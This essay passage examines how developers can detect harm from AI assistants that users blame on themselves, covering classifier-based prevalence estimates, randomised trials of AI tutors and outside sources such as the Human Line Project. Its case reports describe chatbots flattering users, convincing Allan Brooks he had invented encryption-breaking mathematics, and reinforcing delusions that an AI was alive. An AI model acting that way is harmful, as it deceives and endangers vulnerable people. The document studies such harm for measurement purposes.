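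In practice the developer would have only an estimate of the false alarm rate, and when the signal is rare, a small error in that estimate can greatly distort the result. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% would make the formula give 0.23%, more than double the true figure, and an estimate of 1.1% would make it give a negative number. To measure the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 conversations without self-blame. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak classifier makes the correction even less stable. If the classifier flags nothing, no correction is possible, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports from a system that checked the work of AI agents.

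The formula also assumes that error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the conversations the developer wants to measure, which is worth checking. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that when language models labelled comments on web forums, their errors depended on where a comment stood in the conversation. This bias was present even when the models agreed well with human labels, and correcting for the measured error rates didn't remove it. The bias didn't appear in chatbot dialogues, but an AI tutor's classifier could still make more mistakes with, say, teenagers' jokes about being stupid.

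A more reliable approach is to use the classifier to choose which conversations people read. Pinterest does this for posts that break its rules, with a language model as the reader. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes risky-looking posts more likely to enter the sample, then weights each post to correct for this. A post with a tenth of the usual chance of selection counts ten times as much.

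In the tutor example, people could read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 1,000 of the rest. They would find about 74 real cases in the flagged sample, which implies about 80 among all the flagged conversations. They would probably find none in the other sample, but up to about 300 cases could still be missed among the unflagged conversations. The developer could then say with some confidence that at least 60 or so conversations in 100,000 contain self-blame and that the total is probably below 400. Reading 2,000 conversations chosen at random would find only about two cases.

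Across Pinterest's policies, the measured prevalence of rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with user reports that reviewers had confirmed. Pinterest's example shows that a company can measure prevalence every day, and that the results can differ a good deal from the complaints it receives. It doesn't show that users blamed themselves, since many people simply don't report posts.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

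The best-known figures of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published that October.

| Area | Users active in a given week | Messages | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | Possible signs of a related mental health emergency |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | For users, explicit signs of possible planning or intent; for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
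| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT |

OpenAI's guide gives exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations as an example of concerning reliance. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the percentages together would count them more than once. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by early 2026, and 0.15% of 900 million is about 1.35 million people.

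OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them considerably. The announcement gives no error rates for the detection system. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two thirds of a 0.15% estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

The figures also don't show what caused the distress. Some people who write to ChatGPT about suicide would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. The statistics student wouldn't appear in any of the three categories.

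### Matching conversations with survey answers

Phang and colleagues also compared what people wrote in their conversations with what they said in a short survey. They ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from especially heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random sample of its other users. The survey received 4,076 replies, but the comparison required people who held most of their conversations in English, and only about 400 of those who replied did.

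Survey respondents who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the classifiers more often, including those for affection and for seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the survey asked how people saw and used ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether conversations that triggered the classifiers were associated with worse outcomes.

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users over time. Most of these users rarely triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in over half of their conversations. For some users, the share of conversations that triggered a classifier rose over the months, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives caused the increase.

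An AI tutor's developer could use the same method to find out how often people who blame themselves say so in the chat. Suppose 300 students who failed the exam blame their own ability when they answer the outcome-first questionnaire. With their permission, the developer searches their conversations and finds that 30 of them ever wrote anything self-critical to the tutor. A classifier with 80% sensitivity would flag 24 of the 30. The correction formula would raise the estimate from 24 to 30, but not to 300, because it corrects only for the classifier's errors and not for self-blame that students never typed.

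### What human reviewers can keep up with

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages but couldn't keep up with the disturbing content. One member, Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

A much larger team probably wouldn't keep up either, by a rough calculation. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. If 0.05% of them contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, that would be 1.3 million messages a day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each could read 480 in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would need about 2,700 reviewers on duty every day, even if the classifier raised no false alarms. If only 7% of the classifier's alerts were right, OpenAI would need nearly 39,000.

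Reviewers can do far more for measurement. One person spending five minutes on each of the 2,000 conversations in the tutor example would finish in about a month. OpenAI already pays for more reading than that. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate possible replies. The contractors are instructed to escalate potential safety concerns, but they mainly judge whether a reply is clear, accurate and warm. The statistics tutor's solutions would probably meet those standards.

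### What the transcript leaves out

The tutor's records end before the exam, so they don't show that the student failed it. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows. The AI judge could identify the fault because the user came back, surprised and annoyed, to describe the lost data. Another user might have assumed that they had run the macro wrongly and restored what they could from an old copy. The conversation would then have ended with a macro that seemed to work and no mention of the lost data.

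A single conversation may also look harmless without the ones before it. A request for a worked solution means little unless it is, say, one of 200 in a row with no attempt by the student. Moore and colleagues' model was given only three earlier messages alongside each one it labelled. OpenAI has been working on "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. A developer could link each student's conversations to count a pattern such as requests for solutions, though this would reduce privacy somewhat.

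Other conversations never reach the analysis because people delete them, use temporary modes or refuse to let the company use their data. Sheahan's method covers only users whose settings allow it. If people are more likely to delete conversations that embarrass them, the remaining records will underrepresent self-blame.

People also differ in how readily they criticise themselves. In some settings "sorry, I'm being slow" is ordinary politeness, and in others people would rarely write it even if they felt it. Suppose 1,000 users in each of two countries blame themselves for a failure, and 40% say so in one country but only 10% in the other. A classifier that caught every such statement would find 400 cases in the first country and 100 in the second, and the developer might conclude that its product did four times as much harm in the first. Existing research offers little help, because Phang,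 Potts, Moore, Saito and their colleagues all restricted their analyses to English conversations. The developer would need native speakers to write and test a separate guide for each language, and surveys to measure how often people who blame themselves say so.

### The privacy objection

Many people tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell a friend, and a search for self-blame would target some of the most humiliating of these. The prompts Cox saw had no usernames, but some came with a summary of the person's earlier use, which could include where they might live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI runs the conversations through a filter that removes personal details, but admits the filter can miss some.

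The consequences of having a conversation read can go beyond embarrassment. When OpenAI detects plans to harm others in a conversation, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban accounts. The technology site Techdirt described the company's announcement as a plan to "spy on user conversations and report them to law enforcement". People who expect this may stop confiding in the assistant. They could then miss out on help, and the records would be less informative.

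The objection is much stronger against acting on individual alerts than against counting them. With the classifier in the tutor example, a developer that contacted every flagged student would be wrong about 13 out of 14. But a developer can estimate prevalence without knowing who anyone is. Phang and colleagues' system stored only the categories that the classifiers produced, linked to internal user identifiers so that the researchers could follow people over time. No person read the conversations. A developer that wanted only totals could drop the identifiers and suppress results for very small groups.

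Aggregation alone is not enough, because somebody has to read real conversations to measure the classifier's errors. The developer could ask users for permission to read theirs. Moore and colleagues studied conversations that participants had chosen to share, and a support group removed identifying details from some of them before the researchers saw them.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that lets people donate a ChatGPT conversation with an account of what they wanted and how it went. In a two-week pilot, 26 students sent in 206 reports. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% of the conversations failed to achieve what the student wanted. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's own comment or rating indicated one, so this method, like the thumbs buttons, would miss the statistics student. A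 developer could use a second form a few weeks later to ask how the exam went.

People who donate their conversations are unlikely to be typical users. The MonitrLLM researchers rightly told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, but that instruction would exclude many of the messages needed to find self-blame. A developer could invite a random sample of users to donate, as it would for outcome tracking, and let them remove passages before anyone reads the conversations. It could then measure the classifier's errors on the donated conversations and run the classifier automatically on the rest, provided it treated those error rates as less certain for users who declined.

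## Comparing groups so that nobody has to assign blame

A developer can randomly assign students to one of two tutors and compare how the groups do, to find out whether a different tutor would have helped them pass the exam. A classifier could find every student who calls herself stupid without showing this.

In the earlier survey example, 480 students failed or dropped the subject with a tutor that gave solutions, 120 more than with a tutor that asked for an attempt. That difference is much stronger evidence if the tutors were assigned at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything that preceded it, including talent, motivation and the habit of blaming oneself. Only the tutor or chance can then explain the difference, which would still be 120 even if all 480 students blamed themselves.

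The same comparison can estimate how often harmed students blame themselves. In the example, there were 120 extra failures with the first tutor, but only 6 more students said their tutor had harmed them. Suppose 400 of the students who failed with the first tutor blamed their own ability, and 300 did so with the second. Then about 100 more students failed and blamed themselves with the first tutor, or five for every six extra failures. This assumes the tutor didn't change whom the other students blamed, which a very encouraging tutor might. No published trial of an AI assistant seems to have made this calculation, though it would take only one extra survey question.

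### Ways to divide the users

Comparing people who chose to use a tool with people who didn't is much less reliable. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But pupils who practise regularly may be more motivated, and might have done better anyway. The bias can also make a harmless tutor look harmful, if struggling students rely on it most.

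In a randomised trial, the developer recruits people and then assigns them to groups at random. It compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who never opened the tutor. Dropping the non-users could bias the comparison, because people who ignore one tutor may differ from those who ignore another.

A company that intends to give everyone a new feature can choose at random who gets it first. The University of Maryland did something like this with an AI assistant for its 40,000 students. According to Barshay, the provost asked the researcher Jing Liu to study the assistant before the full release, and Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes. A staged release like this costs little, but the comparison ends when the last group gets the feature, so stages a month apart can't reveal a harm that takes a year to appear.

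For slow harms, the developer can keep a small holdout group on the old version after everyone else has switched to the new one. In a product with 10 million users, a 1% holdout is 100,000 people. Assistants change every few months, and a holdout can also help detect harm that builds up over several updates. Five updates could each make a tutor slightly more willing to give students the solutions, and each could pass its own test, while students using the tutor after all five did clearly worse than students still on the original.

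Developers can't usually force people to use an assistant or stop using it, but they can invite a random half to do so. They then compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, whether or not people accepted:

effect on those who paused because of the invitation = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in the share who paused

In an invented example, a developer invites 30,000 of its 60,000 students to pause their use of the tutor for the month before the exam. Of the invited students, 30% pause and 23% fail. Of the others, 10% pause anyway and 24% fail. The invitation lowered failures by 1 percentage point and raised pausing by 20 points. Among students who paused because of the invitation, pausing therefore cut the risk of failure by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

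This requires that the invitation affect exam results only by making people pause. If it includes advice such as "practise some problems on your own", it may also help students who keep using the tutor, and the formula will exaggerate the benefit of pausing. The developer could avoid this by giving both groups the same study advice. The result also applies only to people who pause because they were invited, and the most dependent users may be the least likely to do so.

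### Students who thought they were learning

The trial closest to the statistics student's case took place in high school mathematics classes. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with practice problems. Some used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI.

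Students with GPT Base got 48% better grades in practice than students without AI access, and those with GPT Tutor got 127% better grades. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, though it didn't raise unaided grades either. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

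The students hadn't noticed. PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between how much they thought they had learned and how they performed, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. A developer looking at practice grades would have thought both tutors were excellent, and asking the students wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

These results are better evidence of unawareness than of self-blame, because they concern what students thought they had learned, not whom they blamed for their grades. But a student who believes a tutor taught her well and then gets a bad grade has few explanations other than her own ability.

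### Programmers who felt faster

Experienced programmers made a similar mistake about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because each developer did tasks both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers had less effect on the comparison.

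The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% cut. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI. They knew roughly how long a task would take, but not how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. The statistics student has the same difficulty with her exam result.

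The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

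People's impressions are still hard to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier results.

People sometimes notice that something is worse. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a trial in which teachers used AI and their students learned less. The students also found those classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. A survey could have detected this problem without test scores, although students who find a class dull may not realise that AI had anything to do with it.

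### A fall in grades with few users

The Maryland trial found a large harm that is hard to explain. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared 2,379 students in classes with and without the university's assistant. Among classes in the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students in classes with the assistant also took part much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes.

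But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. If these users accounted for the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations, each would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class. Asking a chatbot a few questions is very unlikely to have such a large effect.

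Either access harmed students in some way that didn't depend on their using the assistant, or the groups differed by chance. For example, professors who had the assistant might have answered fewer questions themselves. Chance is also a serious possibility because the researchers randomised only 30 professors, so a few strict graders could have moved the average. Randomisation can show, within a margin of error, that giving professors access lowered grades, but not how it lowered them.

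The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. At the end of the term, only two professors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation.

The study also doesn't show that students liked a tutor that was harming them. Liu and colleagues surveyed the students, but the answers they highlight are about habits, such as users asking their professors fewer questions, not satisfaction. To learn whether ratings would have missed the fall in grades, the university would need to compare each class's opinion of the assistant with that class's grades.

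### Trials that found benefits

Several trials have found that AI tutors help students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave some of 334 university students a tutor while they prepared for a test. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. This is evidence against the assumption, made in the examples about the statistics tutor, that making students try first is always better. Developers have to test that design too, even though it sounds safer.

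*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit. The benefits in *One Click Away* were smaller. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, pupils who used Khan Academy with its AI tutor during remedial mathematics gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In this trial, the tutor was set to coach pupils instead of giving answers.

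Students' impressions and results can also agree. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them all without it. The students with AI scored higher and reported more enjoyment of learning, so a developer can't treat enjoyment on its own as a warning sign.

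Researchers at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on simulated therapy sessions, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 106 of them got access and a daily prompt to use it for four weeks. Their symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*.

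### Loneliness and personal advice

General-purpose assistants have had less clear effects on wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and MIT researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

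The first version of the paper reported that people assigned a voice mode ended up less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, after adjusting for how long each person used ChatGPT. This adjustment is risky because the assigned mode itself seems to have changed how long people used ChatGPT, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Voice and text users who spent the same amount of time may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned modes or topics.

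They also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whatever their group. This could mean that heavy use is harmful or that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but as Fang and colleagues note, holidays or the season could explain this. Randomly inviting some heavy users to cut down would be a better test of whether heavy use harms them.

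In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

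People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than people who didn't follow it. But the gap was just as large in the group that discussed hobbies. Discussing a problem initially made people feel slightly worse than discussing hobbies did, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. A developer who had only the followers' opinions could easily have concluded that personal advice was improving people's lives.

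### How many people a trial needs

For a measure such as an exam score, a useful rule is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the rule becomes:

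people needed per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference between the groups)²

where p is the average rate in the two groups.

| Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Scores fall by 0.37 standard deviations | About 120 |
| Scores fall by 0.23 standard deviations | About 300 |
| Scores fall by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |
| Failures rise from 20% to 30% | 300 |
| Failures rise from 20% to 21% | About 26,000 |
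| A serious event rises from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 | About 80,000 |

A fall in scores of 0.05 standard deviations would be too small for any one student to notice, but it matters in a product with many students. If scores follow a bell curve and 20% of students normally fail, it would raise the failure rate to about 21.4%. Among a million students, that is about 14,000 extra failures, each of which looks like an ordinary one.

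The rule assumes that people are independent, which they aren't when a developer assigns whole classes. Students in one class share a teacher and a grading style, so the trial has fewer independent results than students:

effective number of students = students ÷ (1 + (class size − 1) × r)

where r is the share of the variation in grades that lies between classes. The Maryland trial had about 79 students per professor. If r were 0.1, an invented value, its 2,379 students would be worth only about 270 independent ones, and it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 standard deviations or more. Comparing classes within the same course should reduce this problem, but 30 professors is still a small number.

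Non-use raises the required sample size even more. If only half of a group uses a tutor and the rest are unaffected, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. If only 15% use it, the trial needs about 44 times as many. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, describes trials of an AI reading platform in which nearly half of the children assigned to use it independently never did, despite having time set aside for it. A trial like that could find no harm because too few children used the product.

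### Harm that disappears in the average

An assistant can improve the average outcome by helping most people, even if it harms a few. If an AI tutor raises the scores of 90% of students by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers those of the other 10% by 0.5, the average rises by 0.04. A developer that reports only the average will report a small benefit and leave out the harm to the 10%.

One remedy is to count the people who get clearly worse as well as averaging everyone's scores. Luettgau and colleagues did this with short scales of depression and anxiety. In each group, about 6% to 8% of people got reliably worse or crossed the threshold for clinical symptoms. Without the control group, who had talked about hobbies and worsened at a similar rate, these cases might have looked like harm from the advice.

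The trial's result rules out a large rise in deterioration but not a modest one. If its nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had only around 250 people, and the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. Everybody in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether doing so was itself harmful.

Even a count of bad outcomes gives only a net figure, because the same tutor can cause some students to fail and help others pass. In the example, 24% of students failed with the tutor that gave solutions and 18% failed with the other. From these rates alone, the share who failed because they had the first tutor instead of the second could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. If both tutors had a failure rate of 20%, that share could be anywhere from zero to 20%, with an equal number helped to pass.

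The developer can narrow this down by looking at groups it has reason to think are vulnerable. In Maryland, students who were the first in their family to attend university had an estimated loss in grades more than twice that of other students. Detecting a difference in effect between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results. If it tests 20 groups and the tutor has no effect on any of them, there is roughly a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be affected.

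### Short trials and other assistants

Many trials end before slow harms could appear. The statistics student used her tutor for five months, but one wellbeing trial lasted four weeks and the other lasted 20 minutes, with a follow-up. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains lasted a week for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Testing students only on the first day would have made the two kinds of use look more alike. Measuring too soon can also exaggerate harm, since the dip in wellbeing after personal advice was gone within three weeks.

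Random assignment also helps little if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update compared versions properly, but it measured ratings and usage, which could rise because people enjoy flattery. For a tutor, exam results are a better measure, but schools hold them and the developer may never see them. The developer could instead give both groups its own test, as in outcome tracking. It could also try equally hard to reach people in each group who stop using the product, since the worse tutor may drive away more of its failing students.

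People in the comparison group can also use another assistant, which makes harm harder to detect. Suppose 80% of students with the tutor use AI for homework, and so do 40% of students without it. If the AI tools have the same effect, the difference between the groups will be only 40% as large as if everyone in one group used AI and nobody in the other did. The trial will then need about six times as many people to detect it. Forbidding AI may not help, as METR's programmers showed.

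For most decisions, the developer doesn't need a group without AI. It can't control whether students use other chatbots, but it can choose how its own tutor responds to a homework problem. Comparing two versions of the tutor tests that choice directly, and students have less reason to leave either group. But if both versions do equal harm, the comparison won't detect it.

### Whether it is fair to experiment

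A developer that gives an untested tutor to every student exposes them all to the risk that it makes them fail exams, and learns much less than it would by comparing randomly chosen groups. People may still reasonably object to a company testing this on them. When nobody knows which of two versions is better, assigning them at random treats people fairly. It is harder to defend withholding a version that earlier trials have shown to be better, or assigning anyone to a version the developer already believes is harmful. When the developer suspects that a feature causes harm, it can often test removing it, for example by making the tutor give solutions less readily to a random half of the students already using it.

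Safeguards can limit what researchers learn from a trial. Luettgau and colleagues had an automatic filter replace potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. Using the filter was right, but it means their reassuring results don't show what happens to people who receive bad advice.

A developer could ask for consent to a study of "how different versions of the tutor affect learning", which is honest without suggesting that one version will make students fail. It should decide in advance what difference in results would stop the trial early, and have people outside the product team review the plan. Afterwards, it should tell participants what it found and offer extra practice to those who had the worse tutor. The statistics student would then learn that students with her version failed more often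 than students with the other. She still wouldn't know whether she would have passed with the other version, but she would have a reason to doubt that she was simply bad at statistics.

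## Finding harmed people outside the product and judging each case

Researchers running a trial can tell participants how their group did, but most harmed users will never take part in one, and many will have stopped using the assistant before anyone thinks of asking them. Other people have often seen the harm, though. The statistics student's lecturer marked her exam, an adviser helped her drop the subject, and her parents probably heard about it. None of them has any reason to contact the tutor's developer, so someone has to ask them. Whoever asks must then judge whether the assistant caused this particular person's harm, which researchers don't have to do in a trial.

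### Who sees the damage

Relatives and doctors can see that something is badly wrong without suspecting an AI assistant. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who talked to xAI's chatbot Grok for hours at a time in 2025 and came to believe it was alive. He stopped sleeping and talked erratically. His family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. During this period, his family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. He was later admitted to a psychiatric hospital, where staff let him keep his devices and he continued talking to Grok. His doctors now think the chatbot brought on a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make the connection.

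The BBC reported, in an article reprinted by Hiru News, that a Japanese neurologist it calls Taka became delusional after months of using ChatGPT and attacked his wife. She only learned that ChatGPT was involved when she checked his phone while he was in hospital.

It is better to ask first about sudden changes in a person and then about their use of assistants. Asking these families "Have you seen anyone harmed by AI?" would have found neither case at the time. A hospital could add a question about AI use to the admission form for everyone with a first psychotic episode, much as hospitals have obtained more reports of drug reactions by adding questions to a discharge form. It should also ask other patients, such as those with broken legs, for comparison, because more than a billion people use AI and many psychotic patients will have used a chatbot by coincidence.

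| Source | Whom it can reach | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | People ill enough to seek treatment, whatever they blame | Milder harm, and the assistant's part unless someone asks |
| Relatives and partners | People who can't see that they are unwell | People who live alone or hide their use |
| Teachers and advisers | Students who fail or drop out, including those who blame themselves | People who study alone |
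| Helplines | People in acute distress | Slow harms, and what happens after the call |
| Support groups | People who suspect an assistant, and their families | People who have no reason to look for such a group |
| Online forums | People willing to write in public | People who leave quietly |
| Regulators' complaint lines | People with a grievance against a company | Most people who blame themselves |
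| Donated chat records | People who kept their conversations and trust the researchers | Deleted conversations, and events outside the chat |

For the statistics student, teachers are the most promising source. Her lecturer knows she failed, whatever she thinks the reason is, and may notice that several students with excellent homework couldn't start the exam problems.

Complaints to regulators depend on blame as much as complaints to the developer do. People who complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, generally do so because they think a company has wronged them. But the FTC can also demand information without waiting for complaints. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC could learn from the answers whether a company looks for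 harm at all, which it can't learn from complaints.

### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project, the best-known collection of cases from outside the AI companies, after his uncle fell in love with an AI companion he called AlisS. Brisson was then a 25-year-old entrepreneur in Quebec, and his uncle was an accountant in his fifties. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the uncle cut off most of his family and ended up in a psychiatric hospital, where AlisS wrote to him, "I haven't left you." Brisson launched the project at the end of March 2025, while his uncle was still in hospital, as Patriquin reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*.

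Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to describe theirs in an online form. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he messaged about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and six of the replies involved a death or a hospital stay. His search found serious cases within a week, but the numbers can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause such harm, because he had picked people who were already posting about it.

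Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, was one of the first members of the project's support group. In May 2025 he had asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Over the following weeks it persuaded him that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them. Nobody answered, and he began to have doubts. Google's Gemini eventually told him that the discovery wasn't possible.

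Brooks blamed ChatGPT, telling it that it had made his mental health "2,000 times worse", but he also described intense shame and embarrassment. Brisson's uncle is recovering and accepts that the AI wasn't sentient, but Brisson says he is still deeply ashamed. So people can understand what the chatbot did and still find it hard to tell anyone. Brisson thinks meeting others in a group helps with what he calls "self-shaming", because members see that the others aren't crazy or stupid.

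Jim came closer to blaming himself. During his crisis he suspected Grok but couldn't make his family or doctors understand. After he recovered, he spent weeks wondering whether the episode was a freak result of his own history of a chaotic childhood, a brief heroin addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. Then he saw a headline about Brisson's group. Brisson told him that he knew of hundreds of similar cases, and Jim's mental health worker later agreed that his experience fitted the pattern.

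The support group had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 later that year, Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. The Hustle reports about 400 members in 2026. The project also collects cases, including those of people who never joined the group. It had nearly 250 cases in late 2025, 376 in April 2026, and 414 from 31 countries by early May.

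People submit these cases themselves, and many group members are relatives of the person affected. CNN joined the group's online chat and said it had not independently confirmed the stories. The total also doesn't measure how common the problem is. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, OpenAI's estimate implies that about 560,000 of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The project's 414 cases would be fewer than one in a thousand of that number, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause those people's symptoms.

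The group also turns some people away. In its early days, people who were still deluded joined and posted long defences of their beliefs, often written by AI, so moderators now meet applicants on a video call first. This protects the members but makes the group less representative of everyone who has been through such an episode.

Research that recruits through the group has the same gaps. The Hustle reports that the project helped with the Stanford-led study of 19 people's chat records, and the nine people in the separate Stanford interviews came from a similar online community. If several such studies agree, this may be partly because they studied similar volunteers.

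### When reports rise and harm doesn't

While Brooks was discussing mathematics, a man in upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James, believed ChatGPT was alive. He had spent $900 on a computer to try to free it from OpenAI. He still believed ChatGPT was alive when he opened a New York Times article about Brooks, but a few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He soon contacted the support group and later became one of its moderators.

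Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, was convinced for months that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy, until he saw Brooks on CNN and noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them.

The news caused neither man any new harm, but it changed how they explained what had already happened to them, and a count of reports would have gone up as a result. James hadn't been blaming himself, since he thought he was on a secret mission and saw nothing wrong. When he read the article, he went through both naming and blaming in a few minutes. Jim already had an explanation, and he replaced it after a headline and a phone call.

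If enough people go through this at once, reports can rise sharply while harm is falling. For example, a news story might appear just as a developer releases a safer version of its assistant.

| | Month before the story | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of harm | 1,000 | 800 |
| Reports of new cases | 10 | 40 |
| Reports of older cases | 0 | 60 |
| All reports | 10 | 100 |

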